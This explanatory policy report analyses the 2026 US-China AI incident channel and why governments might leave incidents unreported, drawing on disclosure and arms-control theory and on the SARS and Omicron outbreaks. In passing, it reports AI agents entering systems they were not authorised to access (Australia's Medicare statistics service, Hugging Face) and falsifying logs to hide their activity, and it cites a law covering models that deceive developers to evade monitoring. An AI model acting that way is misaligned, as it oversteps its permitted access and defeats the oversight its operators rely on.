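# Unreported AI incidents between states: how to check a promise of transparency when one side does not share its data

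## AI incidents, agreements to report them, and the problem of silence

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use, failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm, or breaches security or authorisation. It can be an accident, such as a model getting out of a test environment into somebody else's computers, or a crime, such as a person using a model to break into a bank. Some incidents cross borders. In September 2026 the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models, agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about them. They have published very little on how it will work, and nothing on how either government would find out that the other had not reported an incident.

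A case from June 2026 illustrates what such a channel might have to handle. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even without proven harm to a patient, this was an incident because the model entered areas it was not authorised to access. If an access control had stopped it, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could have caused harm but did not.

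An event like this could lead to two different messages. In domestic reporting, a company or agency tells its own government about an incident; here, OpenAI would tell Washington. In notification, one government tells another about a particular incident; here, Washington would tell Canberra. Notification depends on domestic reporting, since a government cannot pass on what it has not heard. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other. The trigger is that agreed threshold, or any other condition that makes an incident notifiable. An unreported incident is one that met the trigger but never led to a notification, whatever the reason.

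Verification means gathering evidence, beyond a party's own word, about whether that party keeps a commitment. A confidence-building measure reduces mistrust or misreading without proving compliance. A hotline, for example, lets each side explain a strange event before the other assumes the worst, but it gives neither side a way to test the explanation or learn of events that nobody mentions.

Judging by what the two governments have published, the US-China channel belongs in this category. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore called it a confidence-building measure within easy reach of both countries, but doubted that they would use it effectively. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing said that the two sides need not trust each other first,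 only admit that they share vulnerabilities. This fairly explains why the channel was possible, but it also means that the channel began without any of the mechanisms that distrustful parties usually want.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The week after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue. At that stage they intended to talk but had no formal arrangement.

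The idea of incident alerts became public on Sunday 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reason as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Bessent presented the idea as a line of communication, not a treaty. Greer kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, though they were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, listed AI among the topics but did not mention the American proposal.

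On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had already held their first AI dialogue under their existing economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials in charge were therefore the ones who negotiate tariffs. Neither government has said whether the incident channel will run through the same offices.

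The agreement came out of Xi's visit to Washington that week. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on 25 September. According to the sentences quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, a forum to discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, with the next round due by November. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". So the dialogue already existed, while the channel was still a promise. On 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the AI channel and said that they would speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

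China's version is similar but uses different names. Its foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, also with a round in November. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business press, describes the channel as one for AI-related incidents. The White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, but Beijing kept using "AI". On 28 September, Guo spoke of "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and of the United Nations as the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The difference may only be vocabulary, but it could matter if the governments ever have to decide whether a modest recommendation system or a fraud tool falls under the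 agreement, because one text refers to "SI" and the other to anything related to AI.

Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, and he said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the remarks from Reuters. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list the areas of work he named.

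Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Global Times (2026), relaying Xinhua, reported that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The article does not mention the incident channel. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese summary included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own summary at that point.

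Bessent described a different commitment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* reported that he told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. So the most serious promise the two countries have made to each other about AI is known publicly only from one side's spoken account.

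There is little evidence of what followed Shenzhen. Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, with preparations running inside the trade mechanism. That single report appeared before the date, so it shows only that a meeting was planned. The next occasion for the two leaders is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but on 4 December he said only that China would have some representation, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). The Romanian report lists deregulation, energy security and new technologies as the summit's main themes and does not mention incident alerts.

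### What remains unpublished

The largest gap is the definition of the event that triggers notification. Within two months, it was a "national security event" in Bessent's proposal, an "SI incident" in the fact sheet, an AI-related incident in Chinese reporting and a "serious incident" in the November speech. These terms cover different sets of events. The Medicare breach was plainly an AI incident, but a careful official could decide either way on whether a model moving through a statistics service threatens national security.

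Experts outside government disagree in a similar way. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Medicare breach happened in Australia, so it would not meet that test, but a similar breach of an American or Chinese portal would. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the Medicare one would probably not meet that test in any country.

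According to EconoTimes's paraphrase, Bessent described each government giving notice of a serious incident involving its own models. That description doesn't settle who should report an incident in which, say, a Chinese company runs a modified American model and the damage falls on a third country. The American and Chinese governments could each sincerely believe that the other should report it.

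Nobody has said who will staff the channel, and previous lines between the two countries have failed because nobody answered. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as The Straits Times recalled. There is also no published deadline for notification. Bessent's remarks created an expectation of prompt warning, but without a limit in hours or days, no notification is ever late, and a government that has said nothing for three weeks can maintain that it is still investigating.

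Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond to it, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. This also makes officials less willing to report incidents, because they have to guess how the other side will interpret a warning.

The public texts contain no means of checking. The fact sheet's sentences on AI provide a forum for talks and a communication line, but no records, no right to ask questions and no regular statement that a given period passed without an incident. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the understanding on military AI either, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two sides may have settled some of this privately. Officials may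 then know how strongly silence on the line suggests that no incident occurred, but legislatures, companies, allied governments and the public do not.

### Four meanings of a silent channel

The US-China channel may be quiet for now because it is not working yet. In November, Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries were setting up. Once it works, a period without notifications will be consistent with four different situations.

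1. Nothing notifiable happened. There were no incidents, or there were some and none met the trigger.
2. An incident happened and nobody noticed. This is a live possibility with AI agents, which may cover their own tracks. When agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting that VOA cited.
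3. A company noticed and did not tell its government, because no law obliged it to, because it read the law narrowly, or because it broke the law.
4. The government knew and withheld the report.

All four look the same to the other government, but they call for different responses. A government that suspects the second should want better monitoring in both countries, and one that suspects the third has an interest in the other country's domestic law. Only the fourth is concealment between states, so an accusation of bad faith makes sense only in that case. A government that treats every silence as the fourth will eventually accuse a counterpart that knew nothing, and one that always assumes the first lets its counterpart conceal incidents without consequence.

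The four cases are also less distinct than a list suggests. Suppose a ministry learns of an event and decides in good faith that it is not a national security event. On the ministry's reading of the trigger, this is the first case. The other government, reading the trigger more broadly, would call it the fourth. More evidence about the event cannot settle the disagreement, because the two governments agree on the facts but not on the threshold. Officials can also move from one case to another without deciding to deceive anyone. A report may sit for weeks while agencies argue over classification, and at some point the delay becomes withholding.

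### Why completeness is harder to check than accuracy

Suppose a state does receive a notification that gives a date, the company whose agent was responsible and a hospital network in the receiving country. Investigators can test each of these details. They can check the date against the hospital's own logs, and they can ask the sender follow-up questions and compare the answers. The recipient now knows where to look, which is the hardest part of checking. If the sender has invented or distorted the details, the evidence may later contradict its written account.

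Suppose a year passes and no notification arrives. The recipient has to ask whether any event among the other country's laboratories, agencies and users should have been reported, with no lead to start from. It also has no total to compare against, because nobody outside the country, and quite possibly nobody inside it, knows how many notifiable incidents took place. Even a hundred accurate notifications do not rule out another incident that went unreported. One proven omission refutes a claim of completeness, but a search that finds no omissions supports the claim only to the extent that it was likely to find any that existed.

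Auditors face the same asymmetry in company accounts. To test whether recorded sales are real, an auditor starts from the ledger and looks for the invoice behind each entry. A debt the company has left out is not in the ledger, so to find one the auditor starts from outside evidence, such as letters from suppliers or payments made after the year's end, and checks whether the matching debt was recorded. Nuclear inspectors similarly distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration of its nuclear material. For AI incidents, the equivalent evidence would be traces that reach one government by a route the other does not control.

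Some AI incidents leave evidence in other countries. If an agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may find traces on its own machines. If an incident stays inside a company's laboratory or a military programme, the evidence stays where the other government has no right to look. Two equally serious failures to report can therefore have very different chances of discovery, and the incidents that come to light will tend to be those that affected another country.

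Omission is also safer than falsehood for a government inclined to cheat. A false notification is a deliberate act recorded with a date and a sender, whereas staying silent leaves no document on the channel. If the incident surfaces later, the government can answer that it did not know, or that the event fell short of the trigger for reporting. Either answer may be true. The other side cannot tell from the incident alone which of the last three cases it has uncovered, because that depends on who knew what and when, and the company and government under suspicion hold the records that would show it.

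## Working out why a government would not report

This section considers why a government that knows of a notifiable incident might not report it. Governments that never learn of an incident are a separate problem, one of domestic law and monitoring. Keeping quiet is not always a sign of bad faith, because several of the motives below would tempt even a government that sincerely wants the channel to work.

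### What a report can cost

A notification has to describe what happened, and a rival can learn a lot from the description. If an American laboratory's AI agent escaped a test environment and got into a Chinese bank's systems, a useful message from Washington would name the developer, the software flaw the agent exploited and how long the escape went unnoticed. Beijing would then know roughly what the model can do without help and how slowly the laboratory spots trouble. It might also learn of a flaw that works just as well against American banks.

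*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in joint research. To estimate the danger that AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would share with a rival. Companies also have secrets to protect. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, worries about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, as has happened around the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning germ weapons.

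A government that reports an incident admits that it happened, and the other side may punish it for the admission. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with their government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. If China notified Washington that a model from one of those firms had broken into a foreign network, American officials could use the notification to justify sanctioning the firm or tightening controls on AI chips. If Washington reported an incident involving an American company's model, the report might lead to demands for compensation or a Chinese ban on the company's products.

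Even a rival that does not punish a government for reporting an incident can use the report later. The officials who read it may be the trade negotiators who have run the AI dialogue so far. The two countries are also arguing about the pace of AI development. American companies have called for a slowdown to improve safeguards, and China suspects that a slowdown could hold back its own developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. A Chinese report that a model had escaped control would strengthen the American case for a slowdown, while an American report would let Beijing reply that American laboratories are the reckless ones.

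A government may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment at home. According to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, China's leaders already worry about AI loosening the Communist Party's hold on information, and the country's spy chief has warned of threats to political and ideological stability. They would not want to be known for having let a Chinese model escape control. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, read the voluntary White House accord on super intelligence as leaving most safety testing to the leading laboratories themselves. A U.S. administration that reported a serious incident to Beijing would be admitting that this arrangement had failed, and it could not count on the admission staying secret.

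The person who first learns of an incident rarely has the authority to notify a foreign government. A laboratory manager tells a regulator, who tells a ministry, which tells the leadership, and at each step someone has to bring bad news to a superior. The superior may blame an official who passes the news on, but an official who withholds it faces no consequences if the problem goes away. Lee and Hedlin note that oversight of AI in China is spread across the cyberspace regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and other bodies. A report can stop at any of them, and each can assume that another has already sent it up.

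Finally, the system involved may be secret. A state cannot report the failure of a system it does not admit to having. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), states have strategic reasons to hide the tasks, data and models they use in diplomatic, intelligence and security work, so the AI deployments with the greatest consequences are the least visible. Proposals for international reporting tend to leave these systems out. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) sets out rules for deciding which incidents should go to international bodies and tests them on ten cases. The rules exclude the Israeli military's reported use of AI to pick targets because they do not cover military systems. If the United States and China adopted the same exclusion, either government could stay silent about a military accident without breaking its promise.

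### A rule for when a government reports

Against these costs a government has to set what it gains by reporting and what it risks by hiding. A simple rule puts them together. A government reports when

C < H + p × K

C is the cost of reporting, the sum of the motives above that apply to the case. H is the value of the help that a report brings. Some of that help may be technical, but a warning can also keep the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is one purpose of the proposed hotline, according to Tom's Hardware. The probability p is the silent government's estimate of the chance that the other side discovers an unreported incident. K is the extra penalty for concealment, meaning everything the government would lose if the other side found out, compared with staying undetected.

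Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a government loses 10 by reporting an incident, gains 2 from the help it receives, and loses 30 if it stays silent and is discovered. Reporting leaves it 8 worse off, while its expected loss from silence is 30 times the chance of discovery. It therefore reports only if it thinks that chance is above 8/30, or about 27 per cent. If it thinks the chance is one in five, its expected loss from silence is 6 and it stays silent. At one in three, the expected loss is 10 and it reports.

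The threshold depends on what K includes. Here the 30 covers all the harm that discovery does, including the blame that an honest report would have brought anyway. If the 30 came on top of that blame, discovery would cost 40 and the threshold would drop to 20 per cent. A negotiator who is told that "the penalty is 30" should ask whether that includes the blame for the incident itself.

The chance of discovery makes no difference at the extremes. When a government would gain more from help than it would lose by reporting, it reports even if nobody could ever find out. When it would lose more by reporting than the help and penalty are worth together, 32 in this example, it stays silent even if discovery is certain. An accident that would expose a secret weapon may well be an example of the second case.

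Between the extremes, the rule predicts that governments will be more likely to report incidents that leave traces abroad, because those are easier to discover. A government may estimate an 80 per cent chance of discovery when an agent damages a foreign hospital, and a 5 per cent chance when the agent does something equally alarming inside its developer's laboratory. The government would report the hospital incident but not the laboratory one, although an engineer might learn more from the laboratory incident.

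### Which terms an agreement can change

Negotiators cannot set these four numbers, but they can push on all of them. Starting from the same example, the threshold moves as follows.

| Change to the example | Chance of discovery above which the government reports |
|---|---|
| None (cost 10, help 2, penalty 30) | 27% |
| Cost falls to 6 | 13% |
| Help rises to 5 | 17% |
| Penalty rises to 60 | 13% |
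| A discovered government escapes the penalty half the time by pleading ignorance | 53% |
| Cost rises to 35 | None is high enough |

The harm a government expects from reporting is the most promising place to begin, because other fields have managed to reduce it. European aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", in which authorities do not punish honest mistakes, and it requires them to remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* contrasts this with the silence around biological weapons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote for the state's governor, argues that reporting systems for companies may work better where the reporters share an interest in the risk, or where a safe harbour protects them. Two governments could likewise restrict who reads a notification, keep it away from trade officials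 and promise not to base sanctions on it.

Aviation is an imperfect model, though, because an airline reports to a regulator that doesn't compete with it, whereas here a government would report to its competitor. A promise not to use a report lasts only as long as both leaders find it convenient, and even if the promise is kept, the rival still knows what the model can do. Removing names also hides less when only a few companies could have built the system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that categories generally have to be detailed enough to separate one kind of incident from another, but a rare combination of categories can identify the reporter by itself.

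An agreement can make help more valuable by promising something specific in return for a report, such as a software fix, a list of signs for recognising the runaway agent, or just a quick reply and a pause before any retaliation. Rivals have given comparable help before. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Similar help is possible in AI where a government can share the remedy without sharing the model that made it necessary.

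A penalty written down in advance depends less on the political mood at the time, but no court would enforce it, so the injured government has to be willing to impose it. That government also needs something left to threaten. American export controls already restrict the chips that China can buy, and each further restriction that Washington imposes for other reasons is one it can no longer hold back as a penalty for concealment. The penalty must apply to hiding an incident, not to having one, because otherwise it would deter reporting as much as concealment.

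The parties can make discovery more likely by agreeing to check each other, as far as each can tolerate being checked. This section covers the theory about that limit after a more basic puzzle about silence.

### Why silence does not give a government away

A government that says nothing might seem to reveal that it has something to hide. Economists have studied the same idea in markets. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and work that Paul Milgrom published the same year describe a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. The seller may say nothing but may not lie.

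On a quality scale of 1 to 10, a seller with a 10 shows it, because buyers would otherwise assume something lower. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 does better to show it than to let buyers assume an average of the remaining grades. The same reasoning applies to the 8 and then to the 7, until silence can only mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling. If governments behaved this way, one with a clean year would prove it, one with a minor incident would prove that it was minor, and everyone would assume the worst of a government that stayed silent.

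Unravelling needs several conditions, which Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter list in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*. The seller and the buyers must interpret the information in the same way, the buyers must know that the seller has it, and the seller must be able to pass it on credibly and at no cost. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that the argument relies on fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Two governments with a vague reporting trigger, costly reports and no common court meet none of these conditions.

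The most important condition is that buyers know the seller is informed. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who may or may not have private news about their firm's value, and Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the analysis in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. When such a manager says nothing, investors cannot tell whether he has bad news or no news, so he can hide bad news by staying silent.

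A worked example shows how much a manager can hide. Suppose there are 100 firms with values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and 75 of their managers know their firm's value while 25 do not. Every informed manager whose firm is worth more than about 33 announces its value, which makes 50 announcements. The other 25 informed managers stay silent, along with the 25 who know nothing. The firms of the uninformed managers are worth 50 on average and those of the silent informed managers about 17, so investors pay about 33 for a silent firm. The manager of a firm worth 20 therefore gains 13 by saying nothing. Investors suspect him and mark his firm down from 50 to 33, but they don't mark it down to 20 because they can't tell him apart from the managers who know nothing.

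The honest managers cannot avoid this, because they cannot prove that they are uninformed. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter also show why full disclosure cannot last in such a market. If investors believed that every informed manager disclosed, they would assume that a silent manager had no information and price the firm as average. Any manager with worse than average news would then do better to stay silent, so the investors' belief would be false.

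Governments are in the same position as these managers. A government whose laboratories had a quiet year cannot prove it, so a government that had a serious incident can pass for quiet too. Concealment is also easier for a government, because every notification has drawbacks for it, while a manager can announce good news without any.

Managers in the model disclose more when they are more likely to be informed, which is good news for whoever designs the channel. If only one manager in a hundred were ignorant, the cut-off in the example would fall from 33 to about 9. A government that everyone knows to have strong domestic reporting would therefore find it harder to claim ignorance, and its penalty for a discovered concealment would be closer to the full 30 than to the halved figure in the table. But in an extension where learning a firm's risk costs money, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter find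 a partial equilibrium in which managers disclose only if the risk and the cost of learning it are both low enough. A ministry that finds ignorance useful may decide not to pay for better monitoring.

All this assumes that the audience reasons well. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player held private information and could choose to reveal it to another. The players with information revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they correctly predicted how the receivers would react. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Intelligence analysts are presumably more suspicious than volunteers in an experiment, but they also get little feedback, because they seldom find out when a silent government was hiding something.

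### Why assurances teach little, and why openness can be dangerous

When a government's silence is ambiguous, asking it to explain often fails, for reasons the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful bargain should always suit both better. In Fearon's example, two states divide 100 dollars, and fighting would cost each of them 20. If their chances are even, war is worth 30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives them more than 30 each. If both are certain of winning, each expects 80 from war, and no split of 100 can satisfy them. They could resolve this disagreement by comparing what they know about their forces, and Fearon asks why they don't.

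His answer is that each side gains by misleading the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions. It may also hide its strength if revealing it would make the state vulnerable or spoil a first strike, and it may hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. A country's AI incidents reveal both its strengths and its weaknesses, so a government could hide an incident that shows poor control of its models or publicise one that makes them look formidable.

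Fearon then lets the threatened state make an announcement that requires no sacrifice. If the other side adjusted its demands to the announcement, every state, strong or weak, would announce whatever led to the smallest demand, so the other side would learn nothing. "We have had no notifiable incidents" is an announcement of this kind, since a government would say it whether or not it was true. A message becomes informative when sending it requires a sacrifice that a less sincere sender would not want to make. Admitting a damaging incident usually meets that test, so the other side has good reason to believe reports of incidents and much less reason to believe assurances that there is nothing to report. Fearon allows an exception where the same parties deal with each other so often that a reputation for honesty is worth protecting. An incident channel could come to work that way, but only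 if each side sometimes learns whether the other was honest.

What remains is to open the books. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a government might refuse even if it has nothing to hide. In their model one state could arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. A deal without any special access for inspectors is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

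Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal creates, which would be lost if it collapsed. G is what the cheating side would gain from its new weapons compared with what it would get under punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss it would cause, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

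This has much the same form as the reporting rule, but incidents are harder to police because a concealed one may never come to light. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a successful cheat is revealed when the new weapons become known, which is why λ appears on the left.

If τ is too low, the state can raise it by admitting inspectors, permitting surveillance or handing over information. Coe and Vaynman prove that if this openness had no side effects, the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. But access reveals other things, so inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Openness has to be high enough to catch cheating and low enough that the watching side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has seen. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

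Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed, with some reason, that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the war of 2003. A government may therefore refuse access out of fear even when it is hiding no violation, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt.

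AI has the features that make the trade-off severe. Checks have to be more intrusive when the item is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods, and Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons on this point. They expect openness to be more damaging to a state that controls its press and keeps the relevant sites in military hands than to one where private firms own the sites and newspapers already report most of what an inspector would see. The American government could therefore accept a reporting duty at less risk to its secrets than the Chinese government could. Coe and Vaynman also note that even a voluntary report can let the reader infer things the sender did not disclose.

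Incident reports require less disclosure than weapons inspections do, however. When the victim is abroad and already holds much of the evidence, a notification reveals little more that would endanger the sender. Coe and Vaynman also show that the trade-off between transparency and security can ease. Over the two rounds of talks that led to the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the parties went from seeing the danger of inspections as severe to seeing it as mild, and a deal with inspections became possible.

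### Two outbreaks that test the theory

Governments have a longer record of hiding and reporting disease than AI incidents. Doctors in Guangdong, in southern China, saw the first known cases of SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, in November 2002. In late January 2003 provincial health officials received an expert report marked top secret, and for three days nobody authorised to open it was available. Chinese secrecy rules made an infectious outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it. On 11 February, after the World Health Organization had asked about rumours, China acknowledged 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

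In early April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to television stations that one military hospital alone had about 60, and *Time* magazine published his account. The official count had omitted patients in military hospitals. On 20 April the leadership dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's total from 37 to more than 300. Worldwide, about 8,100 people fell ill and 774 died.

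Several of the motives for silence appear in this story. Officials feared their superiors, secrecy rules stopped the news, the military kept its own patients out of the figures, and the new national leadership was taking office that March. China also faced little legal risk, since no treaty then obliged it to report a new disease. The reporting rule also explains why China reversed course in April, when discovery was almost certain because an insider had gone public and foreign experts were in the city.

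The rule explains the first months less well. A virus that travels by aeroplane was always likely to be discovered, and a government that weighed the odds calmly in January would have reported it. But the government was not deciding as a single body. A provincial official who kept quiet in January avoided trouble with his superiors that month, and the heaviest penalty fell in April on a minister and a mayor. The threshold of 27 per cent applies to a state that makes decisions as a single body. In practice each official in the chain has his own threshold, and an agreement between two capitals may not affect it at all.

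South Africa, by contrast, reported a new Covid-19 variant in 2021 and was met with travel bans. On 25 November its scientists and health minister announced a heavily mutated variant of the virus, which the World Health Organization named Omicron the next day. On the evening of the 25th, Britain announced that it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The European Union's members and the United States followed within days. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing, and scientists there warned that cancelled flights would delay the chemicals they needed for sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, which showed that the variant was already in Europe before South Africa announced it.

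That is a clear measure of what a country can lose by reporting, yet South Africa reported. The rule can account for this. Other countries were already sampling the same variant, so silence would have gained a few days at most, and South African researchers routinely shared their sequences with colleagues abroad. The case shows that a country can lose a lot by reporting, but not that such losses keep governments from reporting. Some governments may have concluded that they should sequence less or announce later, but nobody has good evidence either way, since a government that had done so would not admit it.

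The personal risks officials face in reporting apply to AI with little change. An engineer in Hangzhou or San Francisco who finds that an agent has left its test environment faces the same choice as the health officials in Guangdong, and the same temptation to wait and see if the problem goes away. The Omicron bans also have a parallel in AI, which exposes a weakness in any bilateral deal. The United States and China could promise not to punish each other for reporting, but if a notification leaked, the EU or India could still ban the model concerned because neither would have made that promise.

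AI incidents can be harder for other countries to discover than SARS was. SARS reached hospitals abroad because patients travelled, and any competent laboratory could identify the virus. An AI incident can stay on its developer's machines, and the company can repair the fault in an afternoon without the public noticing. An AI report can also reveal something a competitor wants, which was not true of SARS. If a government reports that a model broke out of its test environment, its competitor learns that such a model exists, so the government can lose an advantage as well as damage its reputation. China and South Africa were answering to the World Health Organization, which had no virus programme of its own to advance, whereas an AI report goes directly to a rival.

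## Comparing how open each country is about its AI incidents

A retired surgeon, not the health ministry, exposed the true scale of SARS in Beijing. AI incidents also tend to become public through channels that governments do not control, and far more become public in the United States than in China. This unequal openness does not show which country has more incidents, because nobody knows how many either has had.

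A country can also be open in some ways and closed in others. Comparing two countries is easier if one asks who must report an incident, to which office, how fast, whether the public learns of it and whether the state may share the information with a foreign government. The United States and China are closed in different ways. Chinese law requires operators of computer networks to report serious incidents to the state within hours but does not require anyone to tell the public. American law requires companies to report rather little to the state, but the public knows a good deal, mostly because companies and victims chose to speak publicly.

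### The route in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law that guarantees disclosure of AI incidents, as Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), wrote in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. The closest law is a 2022 act on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Four years after Congress passed it, the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank.

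U.S. states have moved faster than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, in practice a handful of companies. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation.

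The law requires companies to report fewer incidents than summaries of it suggest. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) gives theft of a model's weights (the parameters that make it work) and loss of control as examples of what companies must report, but under the statute both count only if someone is killed or injured. Companies must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one event. The fourth and last kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk.

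These rules usually won't cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a commentator in Harmonious Discourse's *The Courtesy Regime* argued that no state, federal or European rule had required either OpenAI or Hugging Face to disclose it. A lawyer might reply that the agents deceived the developer by falsifying logs, but would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison, which found that SB 53 also has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

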